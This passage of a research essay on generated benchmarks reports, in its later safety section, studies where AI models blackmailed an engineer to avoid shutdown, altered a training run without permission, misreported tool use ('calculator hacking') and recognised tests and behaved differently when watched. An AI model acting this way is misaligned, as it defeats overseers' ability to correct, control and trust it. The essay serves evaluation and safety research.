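| New prompt without filters | 37.5 | 25.0 |
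| Filters added | 81.2 | 43.8 |
| Examples of reasoning types added | 37.5 | 75.0 |
| Best prompt, 16 questions | 81.2 | 100.0 |
| Best prompt, 100 or more questions | 72.8 | 88.7 |

The same change, adding examples of reasoning types, helped greatly on DROP but badly hurt the CondaQA prompt. The decline in the last row is unsurprising, since the team had chosen each prompt based on its result on just 16 questions. The share of valid edits ranged from 98.2 percent for removing a negation to 65.0 percent for adding a reasoning step.

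Sixteen language researchers then compared generated and human-written items and chose the ones that better fitted the definition. Gill and colleagues report that these researchers generally preferred the generated edits, but across all items the preference was slight. They preferred generated rewordings in 32 percent of comparisons and human-written ones in 19 percent. Most other margins were small, and for DROP's added reasoning steps they preferred the human-written versions by 34 percent to 19. The preference for generated edits is clear only among items whose generated version was judged valid by both a researcher on the team and the annotator. That selection removes invalid generated items but not invalid human-written ones.

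Five models then took both versions. The DROP metric, F1, measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the answer key.

| Model | CondaQA accuracy, human-written | CondaQA accuracy, generated | DROP F1, human-written | DROP F1, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
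| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated questions than on the human-written ones, with exceptions only on CondaQA's stricter measures, which give credit only if the model answers a question correctly for several versions of a passage. On the measure that requires correct answers for all four versions, Llama scored 36.4 on the generated questions and 51.2 on the human-written ones, and Qwen scored a point lower on the generated questions. On the measures that use a single kind of edit, Llama scored 10 points lower where the edit changed what the negation applies to, and Llama, Qwen and GPT-4 Turbo each had one smaller drop.

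Much of the gap on DROP may come from the choice of human-written questions. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on a small and unusually hard sample of them, but 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the full test, less than two points below its score on the generated version. DROP's question writers also had to write questions that an older model, BiDAF, could not answer, while the generator had no such requirement. The team kept a generated question only if at least two of three people gave the same answer, which removes ambiguous questions and probably some difficult ones. CondaQA has no such discrepancy between the sample and the full test, so it provides better evidence that generated questions are easier, though the difference is smaller.

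The usual measure of how well two rankings agree is Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The rank correlation ρ is 1 when two orders are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. The five models keep the same order on DROP, so ρ is 1. On CondaQA accuracy, GPT-4o moves from last to first and ρ is −0.3. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests cannot yet reliably replace human-written ones, even for comparing models.

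The evidence for that conclusion is weak because it comes from only five models and about 60 questions. Each score has a standard error of about 5 points, and the models' scores on the human-written questions span only 11 points. When the team put each passage in a separate chat, the two CondaQA rankings still disagreed, but this time the model that rose from last to first was Qwen.

### Why a valid task can be too easy

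Validity is a minimum standard, because a CondaQA question is valid if it concerns an implication of the negated statement, however simple. One passage describes Sigma Octantis, the south pole star, as more than one degree from the pole and barely visible on a clear night. The human-written question asks whether inexperienced sailors could easily use it to find their direction to within one degree on a cloudless night. The generated question asks whether navigators could rely on it under cloudy skies or in light-polluted areas. Both are valid, but the generated question requires only the fact that the star is faint, while the human-written one also involves the star's distance from the pole and the accuracy the sailors need.

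This also explains why reviewers can prefer the easier test. The researchers judged how closely each item followed a definition, and simple items follow definitions closely. Model judges seem to have a similar preference. In a blind comparison for CHIMERA, Zhu and colleagues had o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro rank mathematics and physics problems by quality. Both gave generated problems higher average ratings than problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a human-written test designed to be very hard. A developer who approves generated tasks based on such reviews can learn that the tasks are clear and well formed, but learns very little about how hard they are.

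A question's length is a poor guide to its difficulty, which depends on how much the model has to work out for itself. The human-written CondaQA questions averaged 27 words and the generated ones 18, which Gill and colleagues take as a sign of lost complexity. But in Majurski and Matuszek (2025), *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, the generated questions were longer than the human-written ones, and the generators that wrote the longest questions tended to produce the easiest tests, probably because the extra detail pointed towards the answer.

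### How filters shape difficulty

Pipelines often discard any task that a strong model never solves. Let p be the chance that the strong model solves a given task in one attempt. With 16 attempts, as in Endless Terminals, the task survives with probability

1 − (1 − p)^16

The filter is meant to remove broken tasks, which have p = 0 and never survive. But it also removes some sound tasks. A sound task survives 81 percent of the time if p is 0.1, and only 15 percent of the time if p is 0.01. Failures alone therefore don't distinguish a very hard task from a broken one.

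This makes the test easier and hides differences among the best models. Suppose a generator writes 100 tasks, of which 30 are broken, 10 are sound but too hard for the filtering model, and 60 are sound and within its reach. The filter keeps only the 60. Model A solves 54 of those and none of the 10 hard tasks, while model B solves 57 of the 60 and 6 of the 10. They score 90% and 95% on the filtered test, but would score 77% and 90% on all 70 sound tasks, so the filter cuts B's lead from 13 points to 5.

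The opposite filter removes easy tasks. SKT's rule, for example, sends back tasks that a mid-sized model solves in at least three of five attempts. A task that the model has a 90 percent chance of solving on each attempt almost always goes back, and one with a 50 percent chance goes back about half the time. This avoids filling the test with tasks that every candidate can do, but it is unfair to the screening model and to any model with similar strengths. Suppose two models each solve 50 of 100 tasks, with 25 in common. If the developer drops every task the first model solves, the first model scores zero on the remaining 50 and the second scores 50 percent, although both solved half of the original tasks. The human-written test DROP used the same kind of filter, accepting only questions that BiDAF answered incorrectly.

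When both filters are used, the choice of screening models largely determines how hard the test is. A score of 60 percent therefore doesn't show how often the model would succeed on the generator's unfiltered tasks, let alone on users' tasks.

Wrong answer keys can also make a test look harder than it is. BenchMaker, the pipeline Yuan and colleagues present in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, rates a question's difficulty by how often the generator's own repeated answers disagree with the key, so an easy question with a wrong key gets a high rating. On the mathematics test, adding two steps to correct the keys lowered the tested models' error rate on the hardest fifth of the questions from 62.8 to 51.5 percent. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the earlier figure overstated the test's difficulty. They then raised the error rate to 76.8 percent by showing the generator its hardest questions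 so far and suggesting ways to make new ones harder. But the correctness score from a model judge fell from 1.02 to 0.93, on a scale where the human-written test scores 1. Some of the added difficulty may therefore come from new mistakes.

### Building a task backwards from its answer

A generator can sometimes write a task without having to solve it, by choosing the answer first and building the task around it. For example, it can multiply two large prime numbers and ask for the factors, which may be extremely hard to find. It can also add a bug to a working program, ask for a repair, and grade the repair with the tests that the original program passed. Fisher-R1 takes this approach by simulating data from known settings. DeepSeek's generator solved only 12 percent of a sample of its own tasks, which shows that a model can write tasks that it usually fails.

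Starting from the answer works when creating the problem is much easier than solving it and a program can check the result. It is less useful for a legal opinion or a project plan, where choosing an answer first does not make it correct. Models also had trouble writing a question to fit a given answer, especially a numerical one, in research by Balepur and colleagues that Gill and colleagues cite. A constructed task may also have an unintended shortcut, such as a recent file date that reveals where the bug is.

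Documents provide another form of this asymmetry. In Majurski and Matuszek's pipeline, the generator writes questions and answers from a passage, and the tested model has to answer without seeing it. The generator can therefore write questions that it could not answer without the passage. But the added difficulty comes mainly from withholding information, so the test measures a model's knowledge of the subject better than its ability to work through a long problem.

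Backward construction also helps only if the pipeline accepts the resulting tasks without requiring a model to solve them. A developer who discards such a task because o3 failed it 16 times loses the kind of task the method was supposed to provide.

### Validity and variety

Generators that write the most valid questions do not necessarily write the most varied ones. For *YourBench*, 20 annotators judged whether 2,000 generated questions were valid, meaning clear and answerable from the source document. About 85 percent were valid on average. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 96 percent, but its questions had little variety and were often routine. Qwen2.5 32B had one of the highest variety scores and slightly lower validity. DeepSeek V3 did well on both, so the trade-off is only a tendency.

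Most measures of variety concern wording. When Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for mathematics questions without further guidance, the questions used a narrower vocabulary than the human-written test and were closer together in meaning. Giving the generator random attributes for each question raised variety above the human level on both measures. A third measure was based on which models got each question right, since models that fail one question should tend to fail others that test the same ability. Adding the attributes barely changed this measure, from 0.365 to 0.360. Both values are slightly above the human-written test's 0.349, so the generated questions did not lack this kind of variety, but rewording and changes of scenario did not increase it.

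### Evidence that generated tests rank models well

*YourBench* remade seven MMLU subjects, using a few Wikipedia pages for each. The eight tested models' average scores had a rank correlation of 1.0 with their averages on the original questions. Across the 56 pairs of a subject and a model, the rank correlation was only 0.30.

The second figure mostly reflects changes in which subjects were hard, so it undermines the first less than it seems to. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, scored 91 percent on the original world religions questions and 58 on the generated ones, while its virology score rose from 56 to 65. Pooling all 56 pairs mixes these shifts with differences between models. I used the published scores to calculate the rank correlation between models' original and generated results separately for astronomy, social science, virology and world religions, and it was between 0.81 and 0.93. The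 order of the models was therefore fairly stable within each subject, even though their scores were not.

The perfect correlation still involved some luck. When the published subject scores are averaged, an older 72-billion-parameter Qwen model is only 0.2 points above Qwen2.5 7B on the generated test, and each average has a standard error of about one point. The generated social science questions also barely separate the better models. Seven of the eight score between 46 and 52 percent, compared with 80 to 92 on the original. A large number of faulty questions is a plausible explanation, because the stronger models should have stood out more if the questions were only harder.

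Majurski and Matuszek compared generated and human-written questions on 12 question-answering datasets. With multiple-choice questions pooled from five generators, the rank correlation between the two tests was 0.91 across 13 models. It ranged from 0.25 to 0.92 for single generators, and was only 0.61 for pooled open-ended questions. The best single generator, Llama 4 Maverick, had also reworded the human-written questions to make sense without the passage, which may have made the two tests more alike. The team reports little difference when other models did the rewording. A cleaner check used open textbooks to remake six subjects of MMLU-Pro and gave a correlation of 0.83. The two researchers read 120 of the textbook questions and found that 7.5 percent were faulty.

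Yuan and colleagues ranked 12 models on tests generated by BenchMaker and on human-written tests of mathematics, language understanding and common sense, and report an average rank correlation of 0.97. BenchMaker is given only a short description of the abilities to test, so it is not rewriting the human-written questions. It also had a 7.5 percent error rate. Of 80 questions checked by hand, three had a wrong answer key and three had no correct option. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 15 percent. A model judge caught only three of the six faulty questions.

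Yuan and colleagues argue that such errors need not affect rankings. Let K be the share of faulty questions, and suppose that models A and B score equally well on them. If their observed scores are a and b, the difference between their true scores is

(a − b) / (1 − K)

Faulty questions shrink the observed difference and its standard error by the same factor, so model A's lead is as statistically significant as before. This assumes that both models score equally on the faulty questions. Self-bias makes that doubtful when one of the models generated the test.

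### Rankings that changed or inverted

van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, tested systems that search a set of documents and pass the results to a language model, which writes the answer. They used two public datasets and two from the software company Pega, with about 100 human-written and 100 generated questions for each. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of systems that both tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

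One experiment used a single answering model and compared four search settings, which differed mainly in how much text the system retrieved. The rankings from the generated and human-written tests agreed fairly well, with an average τ of 0.84 on one measure of answer quality and 0.67 on two others. A second experiment compared different answering models under the same search settings. In that experiment, τ was often low and sometimes negative, and on some measures the models that ranked lower on the human-written test ranked higher on the generated one.

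van Elburg and colleagues suggest two reasons. The generated questions were simpler and more specific than real users' questions, which were often vague. GPT-4o also wrote the questions and was one of the five answering models, so the test may have suited its style. Both experiments are small. Four systems form only six pairs, so one reversed pair lowers τ by a third, and the team did not test for statistical significance. The first experiment was also an easier case, because retrieving more text usually helped on either test.

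*EVALBUILDER* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a newer study that used much stronger models and a harder target. It gave AI agents 16 hours to write a cheap test of about 50 tasks that would rank models in the same order as an expensive one, either SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each agent could see the scores and work records of seven models and adjust its tasks and grading code to match. Three more models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, stayed hidden until the end.

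The best low-cost test for Terminal-Bench put 31 of 45 pairs of models in the right order (69 percent), and the best one for SWE-bench did so for 26 of 42 (62 percent). Guessing would get about 50 percent right. Five of the ten tests did worse than that, partly because ties counted as errors. Six shrank the differences between models to less than half their original spread.

These agents had a harder task than BenchMaker because they had to replace long stretches of agent work with prompts and graded responses, while BenchMaker replaced multiple-choice questions with other multiple-choice questions. The results show that current generators are far from producing a cheap substitute for a long agent benchmark, but not that generated agent tasks of the same length would rank models as badly.

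### Why the studies disagree

| Generated test | Human-written test | Models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *YourBench* | Seven MMLU subjects, averaged | 8 | 1.00 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Three benchmarks, averaged | 12 | 0.97 |
| Majurski and Matuszek, five generators | 12 datasets, multiple choice | 13 | 0.91 |
| Majurski and Matuszek, textbooks | Six MMLU-Pro subjects | 13 | 0.83 |
| Gill and colleagues | DROP | 5 | 1.00 |
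| Gill and colleagues | CondaQA accuracy | 5 | −0.30 |
| Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, highest value | SWE-bench Verified | 10 | 0.59 |
| Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, highest value | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 10 | 0.47 |

Much of the difference comes from how much the models differ in ability. Suppose a model's score on each test is its general ability plus a deviation specific to that test. If ability has variance V across the models, and the deviations are independent with variance E, the correlation between the two tests is V/(V + E). With a standard deviation of 15 points for ability and 5 points for the deviations, the correlation is 225/(225 + 25) = 0.90. If the models are more closely matched, so that the standard deviation of ability is only 3 points, the correlation falls to 9/(9 + 25) = 0.26.

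The models in YourBench's comparison range from Llama 2 7B to Qwen2.5 72B, and almost any test of knowledge would rank the first below the second. When models differ that much in ability, even benchmarks of different skills rank them similarly. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports an average rank correlation of 0.79 between pairs of 12 benchmarks, using scores from 421 models. A generated copy of a benchmark should correlate more strongly than that with the original, and YourBench's 0.83 is only slightly higher. When models are close in ability, even a sound test can seem unrelated to it. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.21 between scores on a set of chess puzzles and estimated capability among 20 models of similar ability.

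A high correlation between rankings doesn't rule out errors about the models a buyer is choosing between. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests how well models predict the effects of changes in companies, compared its ranking of 12 models with their ranking on real changes. The correlation was 0.92, but the model that came second on the benchmark came fifth on the real changes, where the models in the middle of the ranking had similar scores.

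Some of these errors are due to chance, and larger tests reduce them. Suppose two models' true scores are 60 and 62 percent. On 500 tasks, the better model scores higher about 74 percent of the time. Two independent 500-task tests drawn from the same population would therefore agree on the order only about 62 percent of the time (0.74² + 0.26²). With 10,000 tasks each, they would almost always agree. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for machine learning on tables, derives a more general result: disagreement falls exponentially as the tests grow, and eventually depends only on the closest pair of models. This assumes that both tests measure the same thing. If a generated test favours a different skill, and this reverses the order of two models, making the test larger makes the wrong order more likely.

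Averaging over subjects similarly helps because quirks of individual subjects partly cancel out. A developer who wants to know which model is best at virology does not get this benefit from an average over seven subjects.

Correlations computed on few models are unreliable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a rank correlation of −0.64 between two measures of agent safety on seven models, but 0.02 on 18. Another correlation fell from 0.85 on nine models to 0.16 on 20. The correlations of −0.3 for CondaQA and 1.0 for DROP used five models each, so they are weak evidence on their own.

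Most of the favourable results concern model rankings, while most of the unfavourable ones concern scores. A test can rank models correctly even if every score is wrong. For example, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested models on reworded benchmark questions and found that their rankings changed little, although the original benchmarks may have overstated their ability.

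The evidence supports using a generated test to sort models that differ widely in ability, especially when it has the same format as the human-written test it replaces. It gives little support for using one to rank models of similar ability. Majurski and Matuszek do not yet consider their method suitable for frontier models.

### When one of the models has trained on the generator's tasks

All of these correlations come from models that had not trained on tasks from the pipeline under study, so they cannot establish that the pipeline would correctly rank a model that had trained on them. This is an inference, based on the fact that training on the generator's tasks can widen the gap between a model's scores on generated and human-written tasks. Correlations among other models do not show how much the gap would widen.

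Adding the trained model to the comparison might not reveal that the generated test favors it. Suppose ten untrained models rank in the same order on both tests. An eleventh, trained on the generator's tasks, ranks sixth on the human-written test and first on the generated one. It moves five places, and five other models each move down one, so Σd² = 25 + 5 = 30 and Spearman's ρ = 1 − 180/1,320 = 0.86. A developer might call that excellent agreement, although the generated test wrongly ranks the developer's own model above five better ones.

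The argument about faulty questions fails here too if the trained model has learned the generator's mistakes, because it then scores higher on those questions than the other models do.

The closest evidence comes from the EvalBuilder experiment, where, for one of the generated benchmarks, good agreement on one group of models did not carry over to others. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's substitute for SWE-bench correctly ordered 70 percent of the pairs among the seven models the agent could see, but only 3 of the 22 pairs that included a hidden model. The hidden models had not trained on the generated tasks, so this is a different kind of failure from one caused by such training. Some other agents did better on pairs with hidden models than on pairs of visible ones.

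## Safety tests that resemble the safety training

When a capability test overstates a model's ability, users soon find out because the agent makes mistakes in their work, such as getting invoices wrong. A safety test counts misconduct, such as deceiving a user or sabotaging work. If its result is too favorable, the danger can stay hidden for much longer, because serious misconduct is rare and a model may conceal it. A developer who sees a clean result may also stop looking and give the model more freedom.

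Training on scenarios like those in the test can remove the failures the test was meant to reveal without removing their cause. Suppose a sound model misbehaves in 1 percent of test scenarios and an unsound one in 20 percent. The chance of a clean result, with no misbehavior in 20 scenarios, is 0.99^20, or 82 percent, for the sound model and 0.8^20, or 1.2 percent, for the unsound one. A clean result is about 71 times as likely from the sound model, so it is strong evidence that a model is sound. Now suppose the developer trains the unsound model on similar scenarios until it misbehaves in only 1 percent of them, but it remains unsound elsewhere. A clean result is then equally likely from either model, so it doesn't help the developer determine which one it has.

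### Anthropic's experiment with matched scenarios

The best-documented case comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In 2025 it published fictional dilemmas in which models from several developers sometimes behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96 percent of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

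*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer account of the same research, describes how the company tried to train this behavior away. The test averages results from three honeypots, scenarios that give a model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They involve blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The team had Claude generate tens of thousands of training scenarios with a similar structure, such as one in which the model could sabotage a competing AI to avoid being shut down. It then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that did not take the unethical option.

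| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct on the three honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Matched scenarios, plain refusals | 30 million | 15% |
| Matched scenarios, responses with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Users asking for advice | 3 million | about 1% |

The team got responses with ethical reasoning by giving Claude extra instructions as it wrote, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training, so the model learned to reason this way without them.

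The matched 85-million-token training improved results on the honeypots, but it brought no corresponding improvement on an automated audit that Kutasov and colleagues also ran, which covers a much wider range of misconduct. This resembles what Spiesberger and colleagues call shallow generalization, except that here conduct, rather than skill, failed to transfer.

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only discusses it. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much automated defenses should be allowed to do without human approval. The model has no tools in these conversations, so it can't misbehave as an agent. Yet this training used about 1/28 as much data to equal the best result from training on matched scenarios, and the resulting model did better on the audit than either model trained on those scenarios.

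The comparison does not isolate the effect of using different situations, because the advice responses were also better. Claude had rewritten each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. When the team skipped that step, the misconduct rate was 19 percent, slightly worse than with plain refusals to matched scenarios. Using different situations is therefore not enough by itself, and some of the advice data's advantage over the matched data may come from the rewriting. Claude also generated the advice data, so the experiment is not evidence against generated training data in general.

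Other training that did not resemble the honeypots also helped. Training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs cut one model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. A rate of 19 percent is still high, but the drop is better evidence of a broad change than an equal drop after training that resembled the test would be.

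### When matched training is sensible

Kutasov and colleagues call matched training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without substantially reducing it in general. They still think it is sensible for narrow problems, such as a particular jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards). If the test covers nearly every form the problem can take, fixing the tested cases fixes most of the problem. The honeypots are different because Anthropic treats them as a sample of a much broader failure.

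Anthropic trained only two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on the matched scenarios. It reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the original dilemmas. That score is weaker evidence of safe behavior for Haiku 4.5 than for Claude Opus 4.5, which reached it without matched training. Sonnet 4.5 also rarely resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training scenarios. This agrees with the experiment but adds only a little evidence, because Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in many other ways.

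Even an honestly earned perfect score covers only the situations in the test. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) wrote new scenarios for *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* and again found failures, including in Claude models with perfect scores on the old ones. In a fictional AI laboratory, Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered a training run without permission in 13 of 20 trials, though it told the team each time. The researchers were searching for scenarios that would produce failures, so these figures do not show how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

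The evidence against matched training is limited because it comes from one developer that tested its own models, mostly small and mid-sized ones, with its own audit. Automated audits also rely heavily on models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) explains that in Petri, Anthropic's open-source audit tool, a model plays the user and makes up the outputs of the tested model's tools. An audit of this kind is therefore a generated test too. It can show that an improvement on the honeypots failed to carry over to other generated scenarios, but a good result does not show that the model will behave well with real users. Anthropic accepts that its audits cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action.

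### When a model can tell that it is in a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model that recognizes a test may behave better because it expects someone to check its actions, or worse because it concludes that nobody can get hurt. Either way, its score may not reflect its behavior in real use. Generated scenarios can reveal that they are tests by including implausibly convenient tools, tidy messages that no real user would write, or an overly obvious chance to misbehave.

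Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 413 test transcripts and 333 transcripts of real use, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether it was part of a benchmark. Depending on the model, a randomly chosen test transcript had a 0.76 to 0.89 chance of getting a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one, where guessing would give 0.5. Within each of the three closed model families, newer models did better than older ones. These figures measure what a model can recognize when prompted, but a model may never consider whether it is being tested while it works.

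Souly and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, distinguish two things that can reveal a test to a model, the task and the environment. To separate them, they built a more realistic version of Petri that imitates the coding tool Claude Code, and had it simulate ordinary tasks summarized from their own staff's use of the real tool. Generated environments can be quite convincing. When models saw a simulated session and a real one side by side, the best model picked out the simulated one only 62 percent of the time, and most did worse than chance. But when the team used the same environment to test whether models would sabotage safety research, every model tested found the sessions more test-like than real ones.

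Some of this recognition may be unavoidable, because few models today face such high-stakes tasks in real use. Recognition would matter less if the same tasks also came up in deployment, since a model would then be just as suspicious there. But the most useful scenarios for safety testing are those the model has not yet met in deployment, and that unfamiliarity also makes them look like tests.

Some evidence suggests that recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. Sonnet 4.5 had internal activity patterns that appeared to represent that a test scenario was artificial. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that misconduct increased in some cases when Anthropic's researchers suppressed these patterns. The model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so its good results did not come only from recognizing the tests.

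Matched training could make tests easier to recognize, because it shows a model thousands of examples of honeypots. The available figures are consistent with this idea but don't establish it. In Souly and colleagues' scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5 percent of cases without reasoning and 36.3 percent with it. For a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7 percent without reasoning and 17.1 percent with it. The talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* reports that training against scheming at OpenAI reduced it about thirtyfold in two models, while their awareness of their situation increased.

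Models can also learn to recognize tests without any safety training. During an early stage of o3's training that was meant only to improve its capabilities, OpenAI found that the share of alignment tests the model identified as tests in its written reasoning rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. OpenAI worries that if a model behaves well because it believes it is being watched, it may stop when it believes it isn't.

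A developer can't dismiss the problem just because a model never mentions being in a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that a simple measurement of internal activity could distinguish test prompts from real chats in all six open models they studied. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's responses to an honesty test gave no sign that the model recognized the test, and the internal signal barely predicted which responses did. Real chats and honesty questions differ in subject and form, so part of the signal may reflect those differences rather than awareness of being tested.

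### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Another way to avoid recognizable scenarios is to start from real use. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe in detail. It has four steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
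2. Have the unreleased model write the next response.
3. Have a grader model check each response for 20 kinds of misconduct, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools. The share of responses with each kind is the forecast for real use.
4. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models. The team fixed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, and reconstructed forecasts for two earlier releases afterwards.

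The real rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92 percent), while the baseline predicted 7 (54 percent). The baseline consisted of what OpenAI calls challenging prompts, which are real user prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The comparison therefore favors a random sample of real use over a selection of hard cases from real use, and does not measure how well generated scenarios would have done.

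Three of the baseline's six misses were ties on extremist content. None of the models failed on the challenging prompts in that category, so the baseline could not predict a change in either direction. In real use, extremist content remained rare, but its rate rose almost sixfold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 responses. Without the ties, the baseline got 7 of 10 directions right and the simulation 9 of 10. When smaller changes are also included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the baseline in 16.

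The simulation did less well against an even simpler method, which assumed that every rate would stay the same. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecast was better for 11 of 20 kinds of misconduct, but its average error under the scoring rule chosen in advance was no lower. Its advantage was clearer where rates had changed substantially. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast across the releases was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was off by a factor of 21, and it concerned "calculator hacking," in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The team attributes most of its largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which better engineering could reduce.

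Calculator hacking is also the best argument for the method. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, and nobody had written a test for it. Williams and colleagues found that an automated search through the simulated responses would have revealed it before release. This is only one case, and the behavior was fairly common, but a generated test aimed at known dangers could easily have missed it.

When asked whether various transcripts came from a test, GPT-5.2 answered yes for 5.4 percent of real conversations, 5.1 percent of simulated ones, and 98.9 to 100 percent of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests. One of those groups was AIME, a mathematics competition written by people, so human-written tests can be recognizable too. The model relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

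In this experiment, however, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. In a real forecast, the new model continues conversations in which an older model wrote the previous responses, and the change in style could reveal the simulation. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to the last nine messages of other models' conversations, and the identity of the original model still accounted for 8 to 11 percent of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed. Their models came from three companies, so the effect between two GPT-5 releases is probably smaller.

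Agents pose a further difficulty because their next step depends on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tool outputs. When the simulator had no additional information, its sessions passed for real in only 11.6 percent of comparisons with genuine ones. The figure rose to 49.5 percent when the simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, records of past tool outputs and read-only versions of network services. If simulated and genuine sessions were indistinguishable, the expected figure would be 50 percent. The most realistic test for agents is therefore still partly generated, but the generated part is closely based on records of real use.

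### Using public conversations instead

Outside researchers cannot access OpenAI's conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Five OpenAI models wrote new final responses to about 100,000 of these conversations, and the paper compared the rates of misconduct with those in real use.

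The forecasts were rough but useful. In Williams and colleagues' analysis of three of the models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. Individual forecasts could be much further off. The range containing 95 percent of Sheahan and Carroll's forecasts extended to errors of about elevenfold. Errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misconduct in agent work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, than for the rest, probably because WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools.

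Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies by how often a grader found anything wrong with their responses. Eleven of these models had published scores from Petri, whose scenarios are entirely generated, and the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. This is encouraging for generated audits, but it has two possible explanations. Models may have a general tendency that affects their behavior in both ordinary chats and high-stakes situations. Or Petri's overall score may depend largely on common faults, such as making things up or being too compliant, in which case neither ranking is much evidence about rare and serious misconduct. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which explanation is right. The models also span several generations, and tests tend to rank models similarly when the models differ widely.

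### Rare and severe misconduct

Replaying conversations works only for misconduct that occurs often enough to appear in the sample. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. A sample of one million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of including a failure that happens once in 10 million. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take about 30 million conversations. At that failure rate, a service with hundreds of millions of conversations would produce dozens of failures, and even one would be unacceptable if it involved an agent sabotaging a power grid. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting the estimate afterwards, but this would still miss dangers that arise only when a new model gets abilities or tools absent from older conversations.

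Generated scenarios remain necessary here because they can put the model directly into the dangerous situation. What they estimate is one part of the risk:

chance of misconduct in use = chance that the situation arises × chance of misconduct when it does

Suppose a dilemma like the honeypots arises once in a million conversations. With a misconduct rate of 22 percent, the model would misbehave about once in 4.5 million conversations. If matched training lowers the rate on generated scenarios to 1 percent, the estimate falls to once in 100 million. But that improvement is real only if the training also changes the model's behavior in the dilemmas that actually arise, which may look quite different from the generated ones. To check this, the developer would need to test the model on kinds of dilemma that neither the training nor the original test included.

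## Ways to split and check a generated test set

To test a model on kinds of task it has not trained on, a developer first has to decide what counts as a different kind. That decision sets the split unit, which the developer keeps entirely in either the training set or the test set. The unit can be a single task, a template, a source document, a skill or a generator. Some problems remain however the developer splits the generated tasks, and finding them requires control experiments and human-written tasks.

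### Five ways to split the same tasks

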